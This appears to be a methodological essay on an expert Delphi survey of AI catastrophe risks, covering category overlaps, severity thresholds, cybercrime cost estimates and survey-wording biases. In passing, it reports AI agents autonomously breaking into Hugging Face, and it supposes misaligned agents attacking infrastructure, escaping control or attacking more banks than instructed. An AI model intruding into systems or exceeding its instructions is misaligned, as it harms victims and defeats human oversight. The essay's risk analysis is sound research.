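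In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. This was a cyberattack, so the name "weapons and cyberattacks" fits, but the rule excludes the case because nobody was using the agents as a weapon against Hugging Face. The case belongs to 7.2 because the agents' ability to break into computer systems is a dangerous capability and the harm came about through misalignment or failure. It also fits the study's misalignment category.

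This last case could mislead readers of the survey. If a similar intrusion did 100 billion dollars of damage, newspapers would call it a catastrophic cyberattack, and readers would assume the experts had included it in the 21.0%. Under the rule, it would count towards the 21.5% instead. Mixed cases are even harder to classify. If a criminal tells an agent to attack one bank and it attacks fifty more against his wishes, he has used AI as a weapon but did not intend most of the damage.

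### Where the experts put their examples

The experts could explain their ratings in writing, and Saeri and colleagues published three to five excerpts for each category. The excerpts show that at least some experts did not sort their examples according to the rule.

The clearest example is the comment about drones in Ukraine. The expert estimated that AI-enhanced drone warfare had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties, and gave this as a reason for the severity rating of dangerous capabilities. Soldiers operate those drones against an enemy, so the rule would put the casualties under weapons and cyberattacks. These casualties fall well short of a catastrophe, so they don't directly account for any of the 21.5%. But an expert who counts today's drones under dangerous capabilities will probably count a much deadlier drone war there too.

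Another panellist, explaining a severity rating in the same category, listed help for novices with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons among the factors that make extreme outcomes more likely. A third wrote that biology models could pose massive CBRN risks. To explain why the estimate for dangerous capabilities stays above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations, Saeri and colleagues also quote an expert who describes "catastrophic misuse". These experts were following the category's description, which includes malicious people, and did not reserve deliberate attacks for the other category.

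Another excerpt that mentions cyberweapons is weaker evidence. In it, an expert explains why their top concerns are AI-enabled cyberweapons, the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats, and the neglect of AI welfare. The researchers printed it under dangerous capabilities and AI welfare, but not under weapons and cyberattacks, where the first two concerns most obviously belong. Since the experts could choose three categories, this one may also have chosen weapons and cyberattacks, assigning one of the two threats to it and the other to dangerous capabilities. The published text doesn't show which threat went with which category.

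Conversely, one expert's comment under weapons and cyberattacks was a forecast about a capability. The expert predicted that by the end of the five years AI agents would independently overcome any digital security challenge that is solvable today. Under misalignment, an expert warned of "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" by misaligned agents. So cyberattacks appear in comments on all three categories, depending on whether the writer was thinking about the attackers, the technology or the reason for the attack.

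A few excerpts can't show how common these views were. The researchers chose them partly because they reflected patterns across several experts, but also because they were distinct, concrete and clearly written. The excerpts do show that not everyone on the panel used the same boundary.

### Three readings of 21.5% and 21.0%

The experts may have counted the same scenarios in both figures. Someone who thought about an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on power grids would then have given it roughly the same probability under both headings. The comments about drones, novices and biology models support this interpretation. So does the way the researchers introduce the study, with the phrase "dangerous capabilities being (mis)used in weapons or cyberattacks", as if this were a single risk.

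The matching figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the two categories cover the same scenarios. Both have a mean severity of 3.49, and both fall to a 12% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations. But competitive dynamics also has a mean severity of 3.49, and a race between developers is clearly a different scenario from a bioweapon. If the two categories covered identical scenarios, every catastrophe in which a misaligned system used dangerous capabilities would also have to be one in which a person used AI as a weapon, which would leave little room for catastrophes that nobody intends.

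The figures could instead stand for different scenarios that happen to have similar probabilities. An expert who followed the rule would count deliberate attacks under weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment and accidents under dangerous capabilities. This is consistent with the panel's figures, which give misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe. If misaligned systems used dangerous capabilities in every catastrophe they caused, accidents and other failures would only have to add about 4.5 points to reach 21.5%. It also wouldn't be much of a coincidence for two of the most worrying categories to have similar probabilities, particularly since a five-level scale may pull answers towards 20%.

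But this reading would require the experts to have ignored part of the description they were given, which lists malicious people as one of three sources of harm. The comments show that several experts took this source seriously.

The remaining possibility is that one category contains the other, though the estimates seem to fit this poorly. Most people would probably guess from the names that dangerous capabilities include cyberattacks and weapons, on the argument that an AI must be dangerously capable to help kill a million people with a weapon. Dangerous capabilities would then be the larger category, because it also includes misalignment and accidents. Its estimate is higher, at 21.5% compared with 21.0%, but that leaves only half a percentage point for catastrophes that don't involve cyberattacks or weapons.

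### If one category contained the other

Suppose the dangerous capabilities category includes every catastrophe from weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment. Its description gives some reason to include misalignment, since it names misaligned systems as a source of harm. The misalignment category's description also mentions systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power or spread copies of themselves.

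Write W for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks and M for one from misalignment. The chance of at least one of them is

P(W or M) = P(W) + P(M) − P(W and M) = 21.0% + 17% − P(W and M).

If both are inside dangerous capabilities, this can't be more than 21.5%. So

38% − P(W and M) ≤ 21.5%, which means P(W and M) ≥ 16.5%.

At least 16.5 of misalignment's 17 percentage points, or about 97%, would also have to count toward weapons and cyberattacks. Nearly every time the experts imagined a misaligned AI system causing a catastrophe, they would also have to have imagined a catastrophe from people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks. Everything that dangerous capabilities covers and weapons and cyberattacks doesn't, including deceptive systems escaping human control and accidents such as a laboratory leak, would have a combined probability of half a percent.

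An overlap of 97% is hard to believe. Under the study's rule, a weapons or cyber catastrophe requires a person to use AI as a weapon, whereas the usual worry about misalignment is that an AI system does something nobody wanted. Both can happen at once, for example if an army deploys autonomous weapons that then turn on their own side. They overlap more often if misalignment is defined broadly. The study's definition includes acting against ethical standards, and one panellist pointed out that a model may be aligned with its user but not with society. An AI system that obeys a terrorist's request to design a bioweapon would then be misaligned. But even with this broad definition, a 97% overlap would leave almost no room for rogue AI systems acting without a human attacker, which is what most people mean by misalignment.

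Dropping the assumption that all misalignment catastrophes involve dangerous capabilities makes the reading only slightly easier to defend. One expert expected the main trouble to come from many narrow AI systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid. If these together caused enough economic damage, the result could be a misalignment catastrophe without any of the eight listed capabilities. But even if only half of misalignment's 17 points involved dangerous capabilities, at least 8 of those 8.5 points would still have to overlap with weapons and cyberattacks. Whatever the share, the part outside the overlap can't exceed the half-point gap between the two categories.

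The same difficulty appears in the answers for pragmatic mitigations, where the estimates are 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 9% for misalignment. Taken at face value, the first two figures leave no gap, so all 9 points of misalignment risk would have to overlap with weapons and cyberattacks. The published figures are whole percentages, so rounding could hide a gap of up to about one point, which is too small to hold most of the misalignment risk.

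The calculation isn't conclusive, though, because it treats the averages as exact and their intervals are wide. If the true averages were 26.4% for dangerous capabilities (the top of its interval) and 15.1% for weapons and cyberattacks (the bottom of its interval), the gap would be 11.3 points, and only 5.7 of the 17 misalignment points would have to overlap. That combination is extreme, but even a gap of four or five points would make nesting much more plausible.

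The averages are also hard to compare because different experts rated each category. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment, so at least 36 of those who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities didn't claim it in weapons and cyberattacks. If one category contains another, each expert must give the broader one at least as high a probability, but the averages of two different groups don't have to follow that rule. They can make nesting look implausible even when every expert believes in it. For example, if only two people answered, one might rate dangerous capabilities alone and give it 13%, while the other gives 30% to dangerous capabilities and 21% to weapons and cyberattacks. The averages would be 21.5% and 21%, half a point apart, even though the only person who rated both left nine points for misalignment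 and accidents.

None of the three readings fits the panel as a whole well. The categories more likely overlap in part, with deliberate attacks using highly capable AI in both and some scenarios in only one. The experts also probably interpreted the categories differently. Some may have followed something like the researchers' rule, some may have treated weapons as a subset of dangerous capabilities, and some may have counted whatever came to mind under each heading. If so, the average of their answers doesn't correspond to any one boundary.

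### What the individual answers could show

Saeri and colleagues state that all the study's data are public on the Open Science Framework, an online archive for research. If the files keep each expert's answers together, a researcher could test the three readings on the experts who rated both categories. At most 84 experts did so, but the exact number can't be determined from the published totals.

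An expert who counted the same scenarios under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks should have given both pathways nearly the same number of "catastrophic" points. An expert who treated weapons and cyberattacks as part of dangerous capabilities should never have given dangerous capabilities fewer points, and if that expert also rated misalignment, dangerous capabilities shouldn't have received fewer points than misalignment either. If the scenarios were different, either pathway could have received more points. If many experts gave weapons and cyberattacks the higher probability, that would be strong evidence that they didn't treat them as part of dangerous capabilities, much stronger than any evidence from the averages.

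Matching answers would need more care, because some people are pessimistic about everything, and an expert who gives 20% to every category will give these two the same figure. One check is to compare the expert's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks with the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for a less related category, such as environmental harm. If it is no closer to the estimate for dangerous capabilities than to the one for environmental harm, the match probably comes from a habit of answering rather than from shared scenarios. Changes between rounds could also help, because an expert who regarded the two categories as the same risk would have had reason to revise both together.

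Saeri and colleagues do not report such a comparison in the paper or its supplement. Each chart in MIT's *Delphi findings* shows the distribution of answers for one category, so a reader can't follow a single expert across categories. The text beside one chart describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although the experts spread points over five levels rather than choosing one.

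Even if the two sets of answers matched perfectly, it would be unclear whether experts had counted the same catastrophe in both categories. One expert might give 20% to a catastrophe from a misaligned system and 20% to a terrorist attack, and another might give the same answers but count the same attack twice. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to ask for the probability of a catastrophe that belongs to both categories.

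## What counts as a catastrophe

Experts who agree about which attacks belong under weapons and cyberattacks can still give very different probabilities of a catastrophe, because they may disagree about how bad an attack has to be to count as one. The Delphi study's severity scale only partly settled this. Its top level covers very different kinds of harm, and the experts had to decide for themselves whether to add up the damage from separate attacks and whether to count damage that would have happened without AI.

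### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

On its results website, MIT FutureTech gives the exact wording of the task. For each risk, experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" that risk over the next five years. A grid described what the five levels meant for ten kinds of harm. Besides deaths and injuries, it covered lost money, damage to property, infrastructure and the environment, harmful content, discrimination, and harm to privacy, democracy and human rights. The researchers adapted it from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from severity scales by Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech. Four of the ten columns, slightly shortened, look like this:

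| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure damage | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Brief, local disruption at most | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | For example, a city-wide power cut | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
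| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | For example, hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | For example, a nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | For example, several countries without power | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that nobody can end |

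An outcome counts as a catastrophe if it reaches the top level in any one column. MIT FutureTech notes that the experts were told to use the highest severity level whenever several types of harm were possible. A purely financial loss can therefore qualify, as can a "total surveillance state" (the top level for privacy) that causes no deaths or financial losses.

The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is the average probability of reaching the top level in at least one of ten ways. An expert who put the chance of a million deaths at 1% and the chance of a purely financial catastrophe at 20% would have answered 21%, and so would an expert who put them at 20% and 1%. Their ratings would not show which outcome each expert thought more likely.

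### Lives and money on one scale

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in the notes to their paper that the outcomes described at the same level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to quantify.

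The financial thresholds rise more slowly than the thresholds for deaths. "Severe" harm begins at 100 deaths or 100 million dollars, which is a million dollars per death. "Catastrophic" harm begins at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars, which is 100,000 dollars per death. The financial threshold for catastrophe is much easier to reach than the one for deaths, so an expert who thinks mainly about money will tend to give a higher probability of catastrophe than one who thinks mainly about deaths.

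The financial column is also inconsistent. Its top level is labeled "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", but the range given starts at 100 billion dollars, about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A loss of that size, spread across many countries, would not cause an economic collapse anywhere, so experts who went by the number had a far lower threshold than those who went by the words. The infrastructure column has a similar problem. Its example of "continental to global infrastructure collapse" is several countries without power, but a single evening's blackout in Spain and Portugal would match that example and would hardly be a collapse on that scale.

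Saeri and colleagues add that the thresholds may be easier to imagine for some risks, such as attacks, than for others, such as gradual social change. If so, weapons and cyberattacks may rank above inequality partly because experts can more easily picture an attack that reaches the threshold.

### A tenfold rise and a missing range

The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally 10 billion dollars. Before the main survey, six experts completed a trial version while thinking aloud, and they objected that this was too low compared with the rest of the scale. The researchers raised it to 100 billion. They also justify the change on the grounds that some risks already do more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year and that research on global catastrophes usually starts at 100 billion or more.

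The upper limit of "severe" stayed at 10 billion dollars, however, so a loss of 50 billion dollars fits no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without making the answers much more precise. At least one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between 10 and 100 billion dollars. The paper mentions no rule for such cases.

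The gap can change an answer considerably. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance that cyberattacks will cost more than 100 billion dollars and a 15% chance that they will cost between 10 and 100 billion. Her chance of catastrophe is 5% if she counts the middle range as "severe" and 20% if she counts it as catastrophic. The second answer is the same one she would have given under the old threshold of 10 billion dollars.

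### One attack or five years of attacks

The question does not specify whether a level of harm refers to a single event or to everything that happens by September 2030. Each expert's points must add up to 100, so an expert cannot give every level a separate probability of occurring. Five years will certainly include both minor and substantial cyberattacks, and those probabilities alone would total more than 100. The expert therefore has to rate either the worst attack of the period or the total damage from all attacks.

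The written comments show that experts chose differently. One, commenting on security flaws in AI systems, expected frequent "substantial" incidents, some "severe" events, and a low but plausible chance of a catastrophic one. This expert was plainly sorting individual incidents by size. (Anyone who then spread the points according to how often each size of incident occurs would not have given a probability of catastrophe at all, only the share of incidents that are catastrophic.)

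Others counted cumulative damage. A panellist who rated job losses pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as "catastrophic", even in a future where society was flourishing. The lost pay would total exactly 100 billion dollars, and it could reach that amount without any single event causing it.

The clearest example of adding up comes from the comments on weapons and cyberattacks:

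> Cyber attacks already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating.

In the same comment, the expert puts the catastrophic level at "$20b per year" and claims that attacks involving AI already far exceed it. That figure does not appear on the scale, and the expert most likely got it by dividing 100 billion dollars by five years. The same figure also appears in comments on fraud, false information and discrimination. Because the published excerpts are anonymous, the four comments could come from four experts who did the same division or from a single expert.

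The researchers' reasoning somewhat supports this interpretation. They raised the threshold partly because some risks already caused more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year, which would not have been a reason to raise it if only single events counted. But their comparison with research on global catastrophes suggests that they meant single events, because a catastrophe in that research is usually one disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Many experts on AI policy were probably also used to thinking about single events. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) observe in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that AI companies' safety policies typically focus on individual large attacks, while cybercrime does its harm through many small ones.

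### Harm with AI and harm because of AI

Suppose a criminal gang would have stolen $10 million this year without AI, and steals $12 million with it. The attacks that involved AI cost $12 million, but AI added only $2 million. An expert could reasonably enter either amount, since both are harm "from" people using AI in cyberattacks.

One panellist, who was rating AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, asked the researchers whether they meant absolute harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The panellist's example was a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. This might cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance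 wouldn't cover. Compared with that, the formula may have caused far fewer deaths, or none.

The business-as-usual scenario specifies which safeguards exist but not what the world would be like without AI, so an expert who wants to count only the damage that AI adds has to imagine that world herself. She also has to decide whether to subtract AI's benefits. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, and Lukosiute and colleagues think AI may prevent more cybercrime than it causes. In that case, subtracting the benefits would show AI reducing the total damage from cybercrime, even if many criminals used it.

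### The cyber case in numbers

Cybercrime is a good test of these interpretations because people have tried to measure what it costs. Individual attacks are far below the study's financial threshold of 100 billion dollars. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an article from a Washington think tank, lists some of the larger ransoms that companies have paid: 4.4 million dollars by Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, in 2021; 15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023; and 19 million by a law firm in 2026. It would take more than 5,000 payments like the last one to reach the threshold. Victims also lose business and pay for lawyers and repairs, but even WannaCry, a piece of malware that locked computers around the world in 2017, cost at most 10 billion dollars, a tenth of the threshold, according to the estimate that Lukosiute and colleagues cite.

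The yearly total is much larger. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and then made their own, which comes to about 500 billion dollars a year:

| Part of the estimate | Yearly cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money stolen from individuals | $200 billion | Survey of about 10,000 American adults |
| Losses and repair costs of businesses and public bodies | $200 billion | British government survey of 2,180 businesses |
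| Spending on defence | $100 billion | Published figures for the cybersecurity market |

Each part involves much guesswork. In the British survey, 43% of businesses suffered a breach or attack within a year, 16% of those came to some harm, and their worst incident cost an average of 8,260 pounds. That averages about 726 dollars for every business in the country, attacked or not. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this figure to allow for other incidents, which they admit is a subjective judgement. They then multiply it by 1.4 million businesses, add a share for the public sector and scale the result up to the world economy. The cost data include fewer than 80 large firms, so adding or removing one giant company could have changed the average a lot. Their 90% interval for the total runs from 100 billion to a trillion dollars a year.

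Other published estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Some of the highest come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in large numbers. Others, such as three models from the research organisation RAND that go as high as 22.5 trillion dollars, are closer to estimates of everything attackers could destroy or steal than to measures of actual losses. At the low end, victims reported losses of 16.6 billion dollars to the FBI in 2024. Assuming that losses elsewhere are in proportion to the size of the economy, the world total would be about 70 billion dollars if victims reported 90% of cybercrime losses in the United States, and about 630 billion if they reported only 10%.

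This uncertainty hardly matters for the Delphi scale as long as all cybercrime counts. At 500 billion dollars a year, the damage over five years is 2.5 trillion, or 25 times the threshold. Even at 70 billion a year, it is 350 billion. Saeri and colleagues cite the same report, listed on GovAI's website as *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, for damage already above 10 billion dollars. Raising the threshold to 100 billion didn't solve the problem, because by the report's estimate existing cybercrime exceeds that too.

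Only cybercrime that involves AI belongs in the study, of course, and Lukosiute and colleagues don't estimate how much of it does. But the required share is easy to calculate. An average of 20 billion dollars a year is enough, and that is 4% of 500 billion. Combining the two ambiguities gives four different conditions for a financial catastrophe:

| | Counting all damage from attacks that involve AI | Counting only the damage that AI adds |
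|---|---|---|
| **Worst single attack** | An attack costs $100 billion, ten times the high estimate for WannaCry | An attack does $100 billion more damage than would have happened without AI |
| **Total over five years** | Attacks that involve AI account for 4% of the cost of cybercrime | AI raises the cost of cybercrime by an average of 4% |

Nothing like either outcome in the top row has ever happened. The bottom left condition is close to certain because people already widely use AI to write code and messages, and it may have been true before the survey began. The bottom right condition is likely but less certain, because stronger defences could cancel out the increase.

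The 4% is probably too low for this category, though. Most of the 200 billion dollars that individuals lose goes to fraudsters, and the Delphi study has a separate category for fraud and scams. Spending on defence is a cost of cybercrime but not obviously harm from an attack. Leaving both out reduces the yearly total to the 200 billion dollars that businesses and public bodies lose, and raises the required share to 10%. If repair costs don't count either, about 75 billion remains, and AI would have to be involved in more than a quarter of it. That condition might not be met in 2025, but it is still much easier to meet than an attack ten times as costly as WannaCry.

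The condition on the bottom right may be impossible to check. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data on cybercrime are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase due to AI. When the lowest and highest plausible totals differ by a factor of ten, a change of 4% cannot be detected. In October 2030, two experts could look at the same statistics and disagree about whether the catastrophe had occurred.

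The panel's 21.0% doesn't fit well with either interpretation of the question. If every expert had added up all the damage involving AI, the average should have been close to 100%. If they had all imagined a single attack, 21% would be a surprisingly high chance of an unprecedented event, although the category also includes weapons, which could account for part of it. The figure is easier to explain if the experts interpreted the question differently from one another. For example, if five out of every six imagined a single attack and answered 5%, and the sixth added up the damage and answered 100%, the average would be just under 21%, even though no expert had given that answer.

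### A biological weapon

The same ambiguities matter less for biological weapons. Unlike cybercrime, their use doesn't cause steady yearly harm that could add up to a catastrophe. If an AI-designed pathogen killed a million people by 2030, nearly all of those deaths would probably come from one outbreak, so the death toll of the worst event would be almost the same as the five-year total. People could still dispute AI's role if the attackers could have made the weapon without it.

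The death threshold matters far more here than in the cyber case. "Severe" physical harm extends from 100 deaths to a million, so an attack that killed 900,000 people would be rated the same as one that killed 150. An expert who thinks an attack is fairly likely, but expects doctors to contain the outbreak after thousands of deaths, should put nearly all of that probability on "severe". With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, much of it could have moved to "catastrophic" without any change in the expert's beliefs. Hardly any would have moved with the threshold used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was roughly 800 million deaths.

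Even then, the financial threshold could decide the answer. An outbreak that killed 50,000 people might close borders, schools and factories for months, and easily cost more than 100 billion dollars. Suppose an expert sees a 6% chance of an AI-assisted biological attack in the five years. She thinks one in ten such attacks would kill more than a million people, and three in ten, including all of those, would cost more than 100 billion dollars. Her probability of a catastrophe is 0.6% if she considers only deaths and 1.8% if she follows the instruction to use the highest level. She also has to decide whether lost production counts as financial loss. The lower levels of the scale mention "direct financial loss", which suggests it doesn't, but the top level mentions "economic collapse", which suggests it does.

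## How wording and response scales move the numbers

Two experts who agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and on how likely one is, may still report different probabilities if they fill in different forms. A form may list a risk as one item or several, offer three answers or ten, and ask for percentages or odds. Psychologists have tested the effects of such differences since the 1970s, mostly with everyday questions. Their experiments are not enough to calculate what the Delphi panel would have answered on another form, but they help identify the figures that depend most on the form.

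### Splitting a risk into pieces

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew several trees for a car that fails to start and asked people how many of 100 failed starts each branch would account for. Some people saw a full tree, with six named causes and a branch for everything else, while others saw a tree without three of the named causes.

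| Branch | Full tree | Shorter tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Cars fail for the same reasons whichever tree people see, so "all other problems" in the shorter tree should have included the three missing causes and received 8 + 20 + 14 + 5 = 47%. People gave it 14% and spread the other 33 percentage points over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

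*Fault Trees* also found that people considered a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, but that adding detail without splitting branches had only small effects.

People may neglect missing branches because they don't think of causes that nobody mentions, because they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or because they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations and concluded that failing to think of unlisted causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Uncertainty about where causes belong added to the problem. The Delphi experts faced that uncertainty too, since an AI-designed bioweapon fits two of their categories.

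Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned such findings into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If someone compares a description A with an alternative B, her probability for A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

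where s stands for support. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 4. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1/5, or 20%. If a list of pathways reminds her of dangers she had overlooked and raises the support for a catastrophe to 1.5, the probability becomes 1.5/5.5, or 27%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole put them at 58%. Others put heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes totaled 53%.

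To rule out the possibility that the students took the list as a hint, assuming that researchers would only mention causes that matter, Tversky and Koehler ran a test without such hints. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit contains no information about family size, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

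The theory doesn't fit every experiment. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 100% in the experiments they report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The effect of splitting a risk therefore varies with the question, and there is no standard way to correct a survey for it afterwards.

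Still, the experiments suggest that if the Delphi study had asked about cyberattacks and weapons separately, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them would probably have been above 21.0%, even after subtracting any overlap. Splitting the questions about causes of death raised the totals by 26% and 66%, and an effect that large would raise 21.0% to about 26% or 35%. These figures only illustrate how large the effect could be, because students' answers about heart disease are a poor guide to how specialists would answer about malware.

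Splitting the risk in two would also have changed the ranking. Neither part can be more likely than the whole, so each would probably have received less than 21.0%, and one or both might have dropped out of the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks rank so high partly because the taxonomy counts them as one risk.

### Five levels and the pull towards 20%

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias, partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They proposed that people who have to divide 100% among several options start from an equal split and adjust it too little, so their answers depend on how many options there are and where the boundaries between them lie. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

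The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett may have been affected by this bias. It offered six explanations for an AI catastrophe, three of which were about misaligned AI. Someone with no opinion who divided 100% equally would have given those three a total of 50%, which was also the respondents' median. If three of the six options had been about misuse (say, cyberattacks, biological weapons and all other misuse) and only one about misalignment, the same person would have given 50% to misuse. Many respondents did have an opinion, since their answers were far from an equal split. But because half the options were about misalignment, a median of 50% is weak evidence that researchers considered it the main danger.

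An equal split on the Delphi study's severity scale puts 20 of the 100 points on "catastrophic", because there are five levels. The panel's 21.5% and 21.0% are very close to that. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of catastrophe is 2% but moves halfway from that belief towards an equal split. She reports

½ × 2% + ½ × 20% = 11%.

With only three levels, an equal split puts 33.3% on each level, and the same expert reports about 18%. The table also includes a more pessimistic expert, who believes the chance is 30%.

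| What the expert believes | Reported on three levels | Reported on five levels | Reported on ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | 32% | 25% | 20% |

Moving halfway is an assumption made for the example. Nobody has measured whether the Delphi experts moved towards an equal split, or how far.

The scale can't fully explain the panel's answers. An expert whose answer shifts halfway toward 20% would report at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, even if she considered one impossible. Yet six of the 24 categories averaged below 10% under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, competitive dynamics averaged 7%, so the experts who rated it can't have shifted more than 35% of the way on average. The scale may still have influenced them, but less than in the example.

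The pull toward an equal split raises answers below 20% and lowers answers above 20%, as it does for the pessimist in the table. If every expert had moved the same share of the way toward 20%, a reported average of 21.5% would mean their beliefs averaged more than that. The scale could therefore have raised the two leading figures only if some experts moved a larger share of the way than others. For example, if half of them believed 0% but reported 20%, while the other half believed and reported 24%, the average would be 22% instead of 12%. Such a difference is plausible, since people who doubt a risk may have thought less about it and so rely more on the form.

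Some experts didn't divide their points equally. In comments published by Saeri and colleagues, one wrote that they had put 70% on "substantial" and 30% on "severe" for discrimination, which leaves nothing for a catastrophe. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, and a third gave 0.1% to each of the two lowest levels for disinformation. The averages for the leading categories aren't an equal split either, since their mean severity is 3.49 and an equal split would give 3.

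In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, all respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An equal split would again have put 20% on the worst outcome, but Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Five options therefore don't automatically produce answers near 20%, although this scale ran from good to bad, while the Delphi scale contained only levels of harm.

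The response scale matters more for the Delphi study's lower figures than for its higher ones. Saeri and colleagues stress that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. But experts who considered a catastrophe impossible would report exactly 5% if they moved their answers a quarter of the way towards an equal split across the response options. Such a small influence could account for much of the probability given to the least dangerous categories, while hardly changing the 21% figures.

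The effect is even larger when a chart combines several levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots each category's mean severity against the combined chance of "substantial", "severe" or "catastrophic" harm, which it describes as the chance that the risk will cause serious harm. An expert with no opinion who split her points equally among the five levels would put that chance at 60%, because three of the five count.

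### Asking about extinction in different words

AI researchers also change their answers when the wording changes. In the 2023 survey, Grace and her team assigned each respondent at random to one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results in their paper were:

| What the question named as the cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
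|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Answers to the question about control had a higher median and mean than answers to the general question about extinction from AI advances, even though the control question covers fewer possible futures. Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, but AI could also cause extinction through a war in which every system does what its operators want. The probability of the first therefore can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. A person who gave 5% to the general question and 10% to the one about control would be contradicting herself.

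Adding a 100-year limit also narrows the general question, and the answers were consistent with that, with the same median and a slightly lower mean. Respondents apparently accounted for a shorter period but not for a narrower cause. Support theory offers a possible explanation, which is that naming loss of control brings a particular scenario to mind, while "future AI advances" leaves people to think of one themselves. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. That probability could well be higher than the one in the general question, so answering 10% would be consistent.

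People often make this kind of mistake even with simple problems. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked for the probability that three independent events would all happen, which can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept to that limit, however he asked the question.

Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the questions, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI on average, and a difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording. The 3.2-point gap between the means could still be due to chance, but that is unlikely. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is plausible given how spread out they are, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points between groups of this size. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when the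 median was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the general question.

Each researcher was randomly assigned only one of the two questions, so the results can't show that any particular researcher was inconsistent. They also can't show which wording came closer to what the researchers believed, or whether either figure is a good forecast.

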